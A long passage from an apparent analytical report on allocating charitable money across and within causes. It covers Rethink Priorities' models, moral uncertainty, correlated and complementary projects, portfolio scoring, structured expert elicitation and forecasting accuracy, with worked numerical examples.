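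The same result can't show that the inputs are right, or that one split is better than another a few points away. Rethink Priorities says that nobody should read its allocation as the correct split "to the nearest percent", and that many nearby allocations are probably just as defensible. It publishes a single allocation because a fund has to send each dollar somewhere. It says that publishing a range would be more candid but wouldn't settle how to divide a donation. Rethink Priorities could still publish a range beside the single split that the fund needs.

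An allocation that is off by a few percentage points often does little harm. In the earlier example with funds A and B, the best division of $20 million gave A 30%. Giving A 20% or 40% would lose less than 2% of the achievable value, because the last dollars given to each fund do almost the same amount of good. But this holds only within one worldview. Someone who gives chickens no weight would regard the 46% for animals as wasted, and cutting it to 44% would hardly help.

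An allocation also gives 0% to every cause the modellers left out, whatever its merits. The model omits climate change, the protection of democracy, alternative proteins, and "meta" work, which tries to improve giving decisions or bring more people into a field. Rethink Priorities also left out many strong funds because it had no time to assess them. A share of 46% is therefore 46% of the money divided among eight funds, and adding a ninth could reduce any of the shares.

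Grant results can correct some of the inputs. If auditors count the hens that have left cages, Rethink Priorities can revise its estimate of hens per dollar. But Rethink Priorities plans to use its own models of cost per unit of impact to estimate what the fund's grants achieved. If the model assumes 10 hens per dollar, a $1 million grant will appear to have helped 10 million hens unless someone counts them separately. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this approach has limitations and says tracking works better for some areas, such as global health, than for others.

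Counting hens cannot settle how much a year of a hen's suffering matters, or whether a donor should accept a 99% chance of failure. Work to prevent catastrophes also lacks feedback on its main factual claim, that it reduces the risk. If no pandemic occurs, the grants may have prevented one, or none may have been coming.

### Models, expert judgement and simple rules

Rethink Priorities argues that funders should model anyway because informal reasoning has the same weaknesses and hides them. Saying that a project is "unlikely to work" could mean a 1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and the project would be a thousand times as valuable at the first figure. People who reason in words can also unknowingly adjust their argument until it supports the conclusion they wanted. Once a modeller has fixed the formulas and numbers, the result follows from them, and critics can see which number they reject.

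The argument about bias is only partly convincing. Modellers choose the formulas and numbers, and can see the result before they publish it. If they check only the inputs that produce surprising results, they will miss errors that favour the results they expected. Setting the inputs before running the model, and recording every later change, would reduce this risk.

A model that costs $1 million has to improve the results of $200 million in spending by 0.5% to pay for itself. Rethink Priorities also claims that when hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake, even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending $1 million on modelling, but on $200 million that improvement is worth only $2,000. A 0.5% improvement still seems achievable when options differ so much, but only if funders follow the model. On the $700,000 in the first distribution, the same model would have to more than double the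 good done to pay for itself.

Experts can draw on knowledge that no spreadsheet includes, such as whether a charity's director is competent. Someone who knows the grantmakers well may therefore have good reason to depart from the model's results. But few experts know malaria, hens and nuclear policy equally well, and a panel of specialists still needs a way to compare its members' fields. Rethink Priorities similarly argues that people can judge by common sense that poverty and cruelty to animals are bad, but not how much money to move from malaria to pandemics.

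Simple rules are easy to apply and hard to manipulate. Splitting the money equally among the three cause areas would have put 33% into animal welfare in May 2026, compared with the model's 46%. An equal split needs no moral weights, but its result depends on how people define the causes. If they count AI, pandemics and nuclear war as three causes instead of one, the share for animals drops to 20%. The rule also takes no account of new evidence.

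Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, defends another approach, which he calls cluster thinking. A conventional estimate multiplies many inputs together, so one input that is wrong by a factor of a million can decide the result. A cluster thinker reaches a separate verdict from each of several angles, such as a cost-effectiveness estimate, the record of similar projects and the views of specialists. Each verdict has limited influence on the decision, however large the numbers behind it are.

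Suppose a project is estimated to be 1,000 times as valuable as malaria nets, but similar projects have usually failed, specialists doubt the method, and the team has never finished anything. In a single calculation, these doubts would have to reduce the estimate by a factor of 1,000 to change the decision. A cluster thinker who gives the estimate and each of the three doubts equal influence would fund the nets. The argument for this is that people who estimate small probabilities and huge benefits make mistakes they don't know about, and an extreme estimate is often a sign of such a mistake.

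Cluster thinking has drawbacks too. It can reject a project that really is 1,000 times as good. The angles may not be independent, since the specialists may have based their views on the same estimate. And if someone doesn't write down how much influence each angle gets, the judgements that modelling is supposed to expose stay hidden.

The Cross-Cause Model uses bargaining and averages several methods to limit the influence of any one moral view. It does much less to limit factual errors, because every worldview uses the same cost-effectiveness estimates. If the estimate for cage-free campaigns is ten times too high, the error carries over to every worldview. A funder could therefore use the model to divide money between moral views, and use cluster thinking to decide whether to believe the estimates for each fund. That check matters most for the catastrophe funds, whose scores depend on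 the longest chains of guesses.

### How strong the philosophical evidence is

Rethink Priorities says that putting all the money into one cause requires extreme confidence about moral weights, risk and the effects of our actions. Davis doubts that philosophy can provide that confidence. Unlike a scientific theory, the claim that future people count as much as present ones can't be tested by experiment. Philosophers have also revised or abandoned many positions that once seemed secure. Davis therefore recommends avoiding large bets on any single contested claim.

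In Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization*, Davis argues that any approach to comparing causes includes philosophical assumptions, even one that its supporters call non-philosophical, so relying on common sense does not avoid the problem. In his exchange with Laing, he quoted John Maynard Keynes, who said that practical men are usually "the slaves of some defunct economist". Davis thinks moral intuitions, similarly, often come from philosophical ideas that people have absorbed without examining them.

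Moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think or value, might also avoid the problem. If there is no such fact about how much a hen matters, a donor can't be mistaken about it. Davis answers that this removes the problem only if no moral view is better than any other. He adds that anti-realism is more plausible in some of the relevant areas than in others, and that weak philosophical evidence is also a reason to doubt anti-realism.

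A commenter called Lukas accepted anti-realism but rejected the idea that anything goes. He suggested that choosing a moral outlook may be partly like choosing a career, where people can do research but also have to decide what they want from life. On that view, a donor could commit to animal causes without claiming that everyone else should. Davis thought the comparison gave personal fit too much weight. A commenter under *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* argued that people who are unsure which moral view is true can rarely be certain that there is a moral truth, so they should ask what their uncertainty means if there isn't one.

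Davis conceded that he had not dealt with that question, but expected the practical answer to be similar. Bargaining between moral views is a way to look for the right decision if there are moral facts, and a way to settle disputes between people and belief systems if there are none. Under the second interpretation, however, a 40% credence in animal-friendly worldviews would be something like a 40% share of the votes, rather than a 40% chance that those worldviews are true, and the donor would need to explain whose votes they were.

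Davis denies that his argument makes all charities equal. Donors can still conclude that some are better than others, for instance when two campaigns do the same work and one costs twice as much. But his argument doesn't show that they should split their money between charities. A donor might think there is a 60% chance that one charity does 10 units of good per dollar and another does 5, and a 40% chance that it is the other way round. The first charity's expected value is 8 units per dollar and the second's is 7, so a small donor who wants to do the most expected good should give everything to the first. Whether donors should respond to moral doubt in the same way is also a philosophical question, and the evidence on it is as weak as the evidence that Davis criticises.

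### The argument about who built the model

If many of the inputs can't be checked against outside evidence, the people who choose them matter more. On 22 May 2026, Laing posted a worry about the backgrounds of Rethink Priorities' researchers, which led to a long exchange with Davis. Laing said he was not questioning the quality of the work. He compared it with economics, where Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman both did excellent research and often reached opposite conclusions. He also said he wanted far more of the movement's money to go to animals.

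Davis agreed that no organisation in effective altruism, including his own, is unbiased on this question, and that the choice of staff affects the result of a project this complex. But he thought counting staff backgrounds was a crude test of bias. If many GiveWell researchers had once worked on malaria, that wouldn't show that bias explains why GiveWell recommends malaria charities, since it may have hired them because malaria matters. Laing replied that he would be quite concerned if most of GiveWell's researchers had that background.

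Davis also argued that the published record gives a misleading picture of his staff. He said Rethink Priorities chose to study animals' moral weights, risk and digital minds because it saw larger gaps in research there than in global health. He added that he hears complaints from every side, including from animal advocates who find his team too friendly to other causes. Those complaints don't show that the model is balanced, because a model can favor one side and still draw complaints from all of them.

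The two also disagreed about how open Rethink Priorities was to criticism. Laing wrote that it answered critics with polite, well-reasoned defences of what it had already done, whereas GiveWell was more willing to change its mind. Davis apologised for any defensiveness and pointed to his reply about the AI discount, in which he had admitted the figure was shaky. Rethink Priorities has since replaced that discount, and Duffy has accepted the criticism of the GiveWell estimate. Both actions are better evidence of openness than any reply Davis could have given in the exchange.

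Davis thought the model's complexity makes it hard to skew, since researchers often can't predict how changing an input will affect the result. Animal weights and cost-effectiveness are the obvious exceptions, but anyone can inspect those inputs. This is a good answer to the charge that someone deliberately skewed the result.

It is a weaker answer to the objection that many small judgements lean the same way. If ten inputs are multiplied together and each is 10% too favourable to animals, the final estimate is about 2.6 times what it should be, yet a critic would struggle to show that any single input is unreasonable. A rival model of the kind Davis hopes for would reveal such a lean most clearly if its builders started from the same evidence, included more people from global health, and set all the inputs without seeing the first team's choices. The difference between the two allocations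 would show how much the result depends on who builds the model.

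## Adapting the model to a single cause

A funder with a budget for one cause, such as farm animals or AI safety, still has to estimate what each option achieves, score the results and divide the money. Returns curves, attitudes to risk and doubts about other funders still apply. The worldviews change most, because people who have chosen the same cause often agree about whom to help but disagree about how to help them.

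### When moral weights drop out

The weight given to a hen cancels out when a funder compares two hen campaigns. If one frees 10 hens per dollar and the other 8, the first is 25% better at any weight above zero. The probability that hens have moral status also cancels out if the funder is risk-neutral.

That probability can matter again if the donor isn't risk-neutral. Suppose that, if the animals matter, one project is certain to do 10 units of good and another has an 8% chance of doing 200. Suppose also that the donor ignores any chance below 5%. A donor who is sure that the animals matter prefers the second project, because its expected value is 16. A donor who thinks there is a 50% chance that they matter puts the second project's chance of doing any good at only 4%, so they ignore that chance and pick the first.

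The model also keeps moral weights when the options help different kinds of beings. Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool has a version for dividing money between groups of farmed animals. The table multiplies its estimates of animals reached per $1 million by each of two sets of weights, one from Rethink Priorities' average welfare ranges and one based only on neurophysiology, such as neuron counts.

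| Animals | Millions reached | Value with average weights | Value with neurophysiological weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 50 | 23 | 1.9 |
| Fish | 5 | 1.7 | 0.004 |
| Shrimp | 1,500 | 300 | 1.3 |
| Insects | 1,000 | 200 | 0.6 |

These values leave out the risk that a project fails or that the animals feel nothing. When the tool includes both risks, shrimp and insects still rank far ahead under the average weights, and chickens rank far ahead under the others. With equal numbers of delegates for each worldview, most aggregation methods spread the money across groups. In Nash bargaining, the delegates drop fish to give more money to the other three groups. The Borda rule and ranked-choice voting choose shrimp, while maximin, which makes the least satisfied delegate as satisfied as possible, gives everything to chickens. The methods can therefore disagree as much within animal welfare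 as they do across causes.

Weights matter within global health too, because projects produce different kinds of benefits. Rethink Priorities built another version with four projects, including MiracleFeet, which corrects clubfoot, and Heifer International, which gives farm animals to poor families. Under GiveWell's weights, MiracleFeet comes first with 1,299 points and Heifer third with 826. Multiplying the value of income by ten puts Heifer first, and giving weight to the farm animals puts it last. A funder who compares protecting people alive today with protecting later generations also still needs a weight for future people, along with the factors for effects that fade or that nobody can predict.

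### Worldviews about strategy

If the options help the same beings in the same way, the remaining disagreements are mostly about strategy: which theory of change works, when the problem will become urgent and how much others will do about it. Each set of answers to these questions can serve as a worldview. For example, one AI safety donor might expect dangerous systems within five years and trust only regulation, while another expects them in twenty years and trusts technical research.

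The adaptable version of the Moral Parliament Tool lets users replace its worldviews, its projects and the things that worldviews value by editing a spreadsheet. Leaving risk aside, it then scores each project as follows:

score = size of the project × sum of (share of its effect of each kind × the worldview's weight for that kind)

Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* uses it to ask how best to expand effective altruism. It has four worldviews:

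- Mass Movement favours a large membership spread across causes.
- Broad Elite favours highly committed members, also spread across causes.
- AI Elites favours a small, committed membership working mainly on AI safety, and tolerates risk.
- Mainstream Philanthropy favours appeal to ordinary donors, and avoids risk.

The delegates choose among five hypothetical projects: AI safety videos, advertisements for a giving pledge, groups at elite universities, fellowships for people moving into AI safety, and work with the press. For example, suppose the university groups have a size of 100, and that 30% of their effect comes from adding members and 70% from deepening commitment. Under a worldview with weights of 1 for numbers and 0.3 for commitment, the groups score 51 points. Reversing the weights raises their score to 79.

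Rethink Priorities doesn't endorse this version's results. It had no reliable data on what such projects achieve, so it gave them all similar sizes, and the results are sensitive to that choice. Making the sizes equal is a good way to study a disagreement, though not to divide a budget. Rethink Priorities did this on purpose in a version for health care, described in its *Navigating bioethical disagreements*, so that only differences in values would count.

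The tool also uses the same estimate of a project's size under every worldview. This suits moral disagreements, but strategic disagreements are often about the size. A delegate who thinks university groups attract nobody has to express that belief through weights meant for something else. A model for a single cause therefore needs a separate set of estimates for each strategic view, which the Cross-Cause Model doesn't provide.

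A single-cause model may also need a different aggregation method. Suppose a donor gives 0.6 credence to the view that research saves 10 lives per unit of money and policy work saves 2, and 0.4 to the view that research saves 1 and policy work saves 50. The views differ only about facts, so the donor can average their estimates, weighted by credence. Research then saves an expected 6.4 lives per unit and policy work 21.2. Splitting the money by credence, with 60% for research and 40% for policy work, would save an expected 12.3 lives per unit, fewer than giving it all to policy work. Bargaining still makes sense when the delegates represent real people who have to agree, or when nobody trusts the estimates enough to base the whole allocation on one large number.

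### Deadlines and other people's work

Beliefs about urgency affect when to spend as well as what to fund. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder working towards a good outcome from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. It calculates the best spending schedule for nine combinations of arrival date and difficulty. At medium difficulty, the funder should spend about 30% of its money each year in the 2020s if the median arrival date is 2030, about 12% if it is 2040, and about 10% if it is 2050.

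*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models the same decision with different assumptions, and its best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI arrives early. For a donor who expects AGI early, switching between the two models changes the best rate by a factor of about six, which is more than it changes in the first model when the arrival date moves from 2030 to 2050. A donor who compares only different dates would therefore miss much of the uncertainty.

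*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to favour investments useful across many scenarios, but warns that many preparations may not be ready in time if AGI arrives on the shortest credible schedule. A ten-year research programme may look good on average across possible arrival dates and still be worthless if AGI arrives early, so a funder should look at the result for each date as well as the average.

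Cook and Corlouer say their model's biggest weakness is probably that it handles research funded by others poorly. If others will do most of the work anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters. This problem arises in climate philanthropy too. In *How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy*, Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023) say it is often hard to tell whether the chance that nobody else would have funded a project is 20% or 60%. People whose strategic views differ on this can disagree threefold about a grant's value, even if they agree about everything the grantee will do.

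No published model appears to divide a budget within AI safety or wild animal welfare by combining several worldviews. Cook and Corlouer come closest for AI safety, but they report results separately for each set of assumptions instead of combining rival views by bargaining or voting. For wild animals, Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* applies the three kinds of risk aversion described earlier. The three conflict here much as they do across causes, and aversion to unknown probabilities also favours research. The report recommends looking for options that do well under all three, such as reducing suffering without changing the number or species of animals, but it doesn't turn its findings into shares of a budget.

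### Options that succeed or fail together

Projects in one cause often depend on the same assumption. Suppose ten groups are each lobbying for a different AI safety law. There is a 60% chance that the government will be open to any such law, and if it is, each group has an independent 50% chance of success. Each group's overall chance is therefore 30%. If the ten groups were fully independent, the chance that all of them fail would be about 3%. Because they all need a willing government, it is just over 40%, and adding more groups can't bring it below 40%.

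A general formula shows how much spreading the money helps. If a donor divides it equally among n projects with equally uncertain results, and every pair of projects has the same correlation c, then:

uncertainty of the total ÷ uncertainty of a single project = √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × c)

Uncertainty here means the standard deviation for the same total spending, assuming constant returns. With ten independent projects (c = 0), uncertainty falls to 32% of the level for a single project. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 74%, and no number of additional projects can bring it below 71%. Donors who want to lower their risk should therefore look for projects that depend on different assumptions rather than just add grantees. *Three necessary pillars for wild animal welfare at scale* (2026) similarly calls for many uncorrelated bets in animal advocacy, some with quick results and some with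 slow ones.

Shared uncertainty is less of a problem for ranking projects. Ackva and colleagues describe a typical climate grant as having four uncertain steps, which are whether the money is additional, whether it changes policy, whether the policy works and whether the effects spread worldwide. They estimate the uncertainty at a factor of three for the first step and at least ten for each of the others, which multiply to about 3,000. But when two projects depend on the same unknown, it affects both equally, and a funder may still be able to tell which is better.

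Suppose advocacy multiplies the value of a donation by somewhere between 5 and 20, and project A is otherwise twice as good as project B. If the multiplier is the same for both, A is always better. A simulation that draws a separate multiplier for each project would wrongly rank B above A in one run in nine. The modeller has to draw a shared unknown once per run and use it for every project that depends on it.

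Some projects do best when others fail. Bad outcomes for the climate tend to occur together, according to Founders Pledge's *How philanthropy can drive systematic climate risk reduction*. If emissions are high in the 2030s, for example, political setbacks will probably have happened too. Each further tonne emitted also does more damage in a hotter world.

Suppose there is a 60% chance of a cooperative future, where averting a tonne is worth 1, and a 40% chance of a hostile one, where it is worth 3. Work on treaties would avert 10 tonnes in the cooperative future and 2 in the hostile one, while technology that needs no cooperation would avert 4 and 7. Treaties avert more tonnes on average, 6.8 against 5.2, but technology has the higher expected value, 10.8 against 8.4. A funder who estimated tonnes and the value of a tonne separately, then multiplied the averages, would choose treaties.

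### Options that need each other

Stepwise allocation also assumes that money for one option doesn't change the value of another. Suppose the value of a field is the square root of the product of research and advocacy spending, in millions of dollars, because advocates need findings to promote and findings change nothing unless someone acts on them. Splitting $10 million equally gives √(5 × 5), or 5 units. But the first dollar for either option yields nothing while the other has no money, so both score zero and stepwise allocation funds neither. If a third option offers a steady 0.1 units per million dollars, it gets the whole $10 million and produces 1 unit.

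The problem disappears if somebody has already funded both research and advocacy. With $9 million in research and $1 million in advocacy, the value is 3. Another million for research adds 0.16, and another million for advocacy adds 1.24, so the stepwise method correctly allocates the next million to advocacy. The problem is therefore worst in a new field, where some kinds of work may not exist.

Cook and Corlouer use a more flexible formula. It combines research with influence over AI developers, such as personal connections or new policy, into a measure of preparedness:

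preparedness = (γ × research^ρ + (1 − γ) × influence^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number γ sets the importance of research relative to influence, and ρ sets how easily each can replace the other. The table applies the formula to 10 units divided between equally important options.

| How easily one replaces the other | 10/0 split | 8/2 split | 5/5 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (ρ = 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Partly (ρ = 0.5) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
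| The square-root case (ρ approaching 0) | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Not at all (ρ approaching minus infinity) | 0 | 2 | 5 |

With Cook and Corlouer's inputs, if research and influence can perfectly replace each other, the model puts nearly all the money into research, which is cheaper. If research can hardly replace influence, the funder has to spend quickly on influence, because the field has much less of it. In their main results, research and influence each get about half the money. These results depend on ρ, which nobody has measured, and one of them says he gave some inputs only about five minutes' thought.

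*Three necessary pillars for wild animal welfare at scale* argues that large interventions to help wild animals require ways to measure the animals' welfare, ways to monitor them remotely, and models that predict how ecosystems will respond. Knowing how to recognise a stressed insect helps little if nobody can observe insects in the field. Conservationists already pay for some monitoring and modelling, but hardly anyone outside the animal movement is likely to pay for welfare measures. If all three are necessary, conservationists' spending on monitoring and modelling makes money for welfare measures more valuable.

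### Scoring whole portfolios

Scoring complete divisions of the budget (portfolios) instead of one grant at a time solves both problems. The modeller lists the possible portfolios, calculates what each would achieve under every strategic view, adjusts each portfolio's total for the donor's attitude to risk, and only then combines the views.

Suppose a donor has $10 million and gives 0.6 credence to the square-root view. The other 0.4 goes to a view on which advocacy is useless and each million spent on research produces 0.7 units.

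| Research/advocacy, in millions | Square-root view | Research-only view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/0 | 0 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 7/3 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 5/5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 0/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 7/3 split has the best average of any division into whole millions, although neither view ranks it first. A cautious donor might also like it because it produces at least 4.6 units whichever view is right.

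This method is practical for a small field. Dividing $10 million among four options in steps of $1 million gives 286 portfolios, which a computer can score immediately. The Cross-Cause Model's eight funds and 100 steps would give about 26 billion, so a modeller would need a search method that skips most of them. Such methods can miss the best portfolio, and Cook and Corlouer say theirs sometimes does.

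A simpler remedy is to bundle options that depend on each other. If a donor treats equal amounts of research and advocacy as a single option, each million spent on the bundle produces 0.5 units under the square-root view, and the stepwise method can compare the bundle with everything else. But the donor has to choose the proportions in advance, and the table shows that an equal split isn't always best.

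Scoring portfolios still requires guesswork. For four options, a modeller has to consider four returns curves and six pairs, and the options in any pair may reinforce each other, duplicate each other or fail together. A first version can probably treat most pairs as independent. The modeller should concentrate on pairs in which one option would be worthless without the other, because stepwise allocation can go badly wrong in those cases.

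### What mature causes can measure

GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators both choose between options within a single cause without a parliament of worldviews. GiveWell settles moral disagreements before it scores anything. Its weights for deaths at different ages combine donors' answers (60%), one staff member's earlier weights (10%) and years of life lost (30%). It then uses the same weights for every programme.

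GiveWell (2025) compares each programme with a benchmark, the value of giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day. These cash transfers produce about 0.003 units of value per dollar, so doubling one person's consumption for a year costs roughly $330. In November 2025 the bar was eight times the benchmark, and a programme at that level does the same amount of good for about $42. GiveWell calls its estimates extremely rough and uses them mainly to decide whether a programme clears the bar, not to rank programmes above it. When estimates are close, it relies heavily on other evidence, such as an organisation's track record.

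Animal Charity Evaluators' *Evaluation Criteria* gives more weight to reasoning about how a programme works. For its 2025 reviews, staff traced the steps from each charity's activities to the benefit for animals, then rated the strength of the case and their uncertainty about it. Where they could, they estimated suffering-adjusted days averted per dollar. This unit is roughly a day of intense pain, adjusted for the species' likelihood of sentience and capacity for welfare. They also asked charities what they would do with more money over the next two years, and left out plans that seemed unlikely to be effective.

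When an estimate could be wrong by several powers of ten, the evaluators used an intermediate result, such as the number of animals spared or papers published. They acknowledge that these results are much less useful for comparing charities and that there is no obvious bar for a charity to meet. A young field has to rely on such figures for nearly everything. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Wild Animal Initiative* reports that the charity of that name has awarded $4.7 million to 72 research projects and published 16 peer-reviewed papers since 2023, but nobody can yet estimate how much suffering those papers have averted.

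A young field therefore lacks a measured final benefit, studies linking grants to it, and a benchmark for telling good grants from poor ones. It may also have few organisations that can say how they would use more money. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Why Wild Animals?* identifies only a handful of charities that focus on wild animals. Together they have less than $10 million a year, compared with $200 million for farmed animals.

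A modeller can fill the gaps with guesses. *Three necessary pillars for wild animal welfare at scale* estimates that spending about $240 million on the science and one intervention would be ten times as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns, assuming a 0.5% chance of success. At a 0.05% chance, the two would be equally cost-effective, and there is no track record for judging which figure is more accurate.

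Ackva and colleagues' comparative method needs less data because a grantmaker judges only which of two projects is better and ignores the unknowns they share. Their organisation, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has used the method to build a climate portfolio. Founders Pledge says in *Grantmaking methodology for high-uncertainty contexts* (2026) that it aims to release its tool to organisations working on other causes. Such a tool could be used to rank projects in a young field, but the ranking wouldn't show whether even the best project is worth funding.

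## Deciding what to fund first when little is known

Founders Pledge's comparative method can rank the projects in a young field, but a funder also has to decide whether to fund the best one now, and by how much. That requires numerical estimates, such as the chance that a project succeeds and how much good it would then do. Where nobody has studied the field, a funder can base these estimates on the history of similar fields and the judgement of experts, then work out which estimates are worth paying to improve.

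### Comparison with earlier fields

The funder lists earlier fields that resembled the new one at the same stage, then counts how many achieved what the new one is attempting. Suppose 12 research fields began with a few philanthropic grants, and three of them led to a change in the law within 15 years. The starting estimate is 25%, which the funder can adjust for known differences, such as an industry that will fight the change. The funder can also use this figure as the prior when shrinking an over-optimistic estimate.

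Fields that failed leave few records. If another 12 failed and left none, the true success rate is 12.5%. The list is therefore more reliable if it comes from a source that includes failures, such as a foundation's old grant records, and is finished before anyone looks up the results.

Predictions can be far off even when they are based on similar studies. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) examined 47 pairs of a development programme and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, and predicted one study's result in each pair from all the others. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations (a measure of how much the outcome normally varies), and the average was 0.170, because some predictions missed by much more. Errors are probably larger when comparing whole fields, which have less in common than two studies of cash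 transfers.

### Asking experts in a structured way

Structured expert elicitation is a set of rules for collecting people's judgements as numbers. One version is the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried it on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would find on one reef. It works as follows:

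1. The organisers recruit a varied group and write questions about facts that someone can check later.
2. Each person privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best guess, and says how likely the truth is to fall between the bounds.
3. A facilitator converts all the ranges to the same level of confidence and shows the group everyone's answers without names.
4. The group discusses the evidence and any different readings of the question, but doesn't have to agree.
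5. Each person privately revises their answers.
6. The facilitator averages the revised answers.

In step 3, someone might have a best guess of 20 and be 60% sure that the truth lies between 10 and 40. Converting this to an 80% range moves each bound a third further from the best guess, because 80 is a third more than 60. The new range is about 7 to 47.

These rules counter known biases. People anchor on the first number they see, judge by the events they remember most easily, look for evidence that supports what they already think, and give ranges that are too narrow. Having people give their first answers privately stops everyone from anchoring on the most senior person's number.

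The way the experts' answers are averaged also matters. Suppose five experts put a project's chance of success at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.6% and the median is 5%, so using the mean makes the project's estimated value almost three times as high. When experts give ranges, averaging the bounds, as Hemming and colleagues did, can produce a range that none of them thought likely. If one expert says 1 to 3 and another says 7 to 9, the result is 4 to 6. Averaging the two probability distributions keeps both possibilities, so it is safer when experts disagree sharply.

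Organisers can also give better judges more weight. In Cooke's Classical Model, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know. For each question, they give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, about one answer should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest value, one above the highest, and nine in each of the two gaps between. The model weights each expert by multiplying a score for matching this pattern by a score for giving narrow ranges, and ignores experts who do badly on the first.

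*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that this method scored better than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But the researchers judged the results on the same test questions that had set the weights, which favours the method. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten test questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

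The answers to test questions also tend to share causes, so one surprise can lower a good expert's score on several questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimates that the 18 to 21 test questions in three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A young field has few established facts to make test questions from, so weighting experts equally is the better default there.

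### How accurate the answers are

On the reef questions, six of the eight groups ended up more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards. Groups of five to nine people did as well as all 58 participants pooled, so a small field can probably find enough people. Hemming and colleagues had no control group, though, and just asking people to think again might have produced the same improvement.

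They also found that reputation was a poor guide. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy. Participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the men's 80% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time, while the women's, which were somewhat wider, contained it 81% of the time.

Larger collections of forecasts give similar results. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of research results. The average forecast predicted the actual effects quite well, but forecasters tended to overestimate them. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. In *Predicting experimental results*, the average forecast of 208 academics had a correlation of 0.77 with the results of 15 experimental treatments and was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics.

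A recent forecasting failure resembles the problem a young field faces, because the question was new and the experts knew the subject well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete three laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had AI models from summer 2025. The table gives the median forecasts. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

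| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 7% | 5% |

There were only 17 virologists, so their poor performance is weak evidence about experts in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. All 38 had answers by mid-2025, so the result is little evidence of how well anyone can forecast extinction decades ahead.

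A funder can now add AI models to the panel. Vivalt gave several of them the published plans of economics experiments and asked them to predict the results. The newest, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, against 0.082 for a simple rule that predicts the average effect in the other papers. The models' 80% ranges also contained the actual results about as often as they should. On more general questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best systems level with superforecasters. A funder can therefore get a second opinion for very little money. But Vivalt's models worked from detailed plans and did better with longer ones, while the first questions in a young field are often vague.

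A funder can reasonably trust the average estimate of a small, varied group more than any one specialist's, but should expect even that average to be too optimistic about what projects will achieve.

### Ranges and a record of guesses

A model should include the full range an expert gives for an input. If the expert's best guess is 10 and the 90% range runs from 1 to 100, a log-normal curve through those points has a mean of about 27, so a model that uses only the best guess misses most of the expected value. However, Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that putting a distribution on a deeply uncertain input can create false confidence, because the modeller may know too little to choose the curve other than arbitrarily.

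Recording the basis for each number makes such curves visible. An invented record might look like this:

| Input | Range | Basis | What could improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one researcher for a year | $90,000 to $150,000 | Quotes from three universities | More quotes |
| Chance that research changes a law | 5% to 30% | Comparison with 12 earlier fields | A fuller list of failures |
| Years until the government decides | 2 to 15 | Seven experts | A published timetable |
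| Benefit if the law changes | 1 to 1,000 units | One modeller's guess | A pilot study |

The last input has the widest range and the weakest basis. If a sensitivity test shows that it determines the allocation, the funder should consider paying for the pilot study before making large grants.

### What it is worth to find out

The value of information is the expected result if the funder can learn something before choosing, minus the expected result if it chooses now. Suppose a funder must choose between options X and Y, whose value depends on whether a suspected near-term problem is real.

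| | Problem is real (probability 0.4) | Problem isn't real (probability 0.6) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 10 | 46 |
| Y | 20 | 60 | 44 |

X has a slightly higher expected result than Y. A funder who knew whether the problem was real would choose X if it was and Y if it wasn't, for an expected result of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60, or 76. Perfect knowledge would therefore add 30 to X's expected result of 46. If returns are constant, the funder could spend up to 39% of the budget to get that knowledge and still do at least as well as by choosing X now, because the remaining 61% would achieve 0.61 × 76, or about 46.

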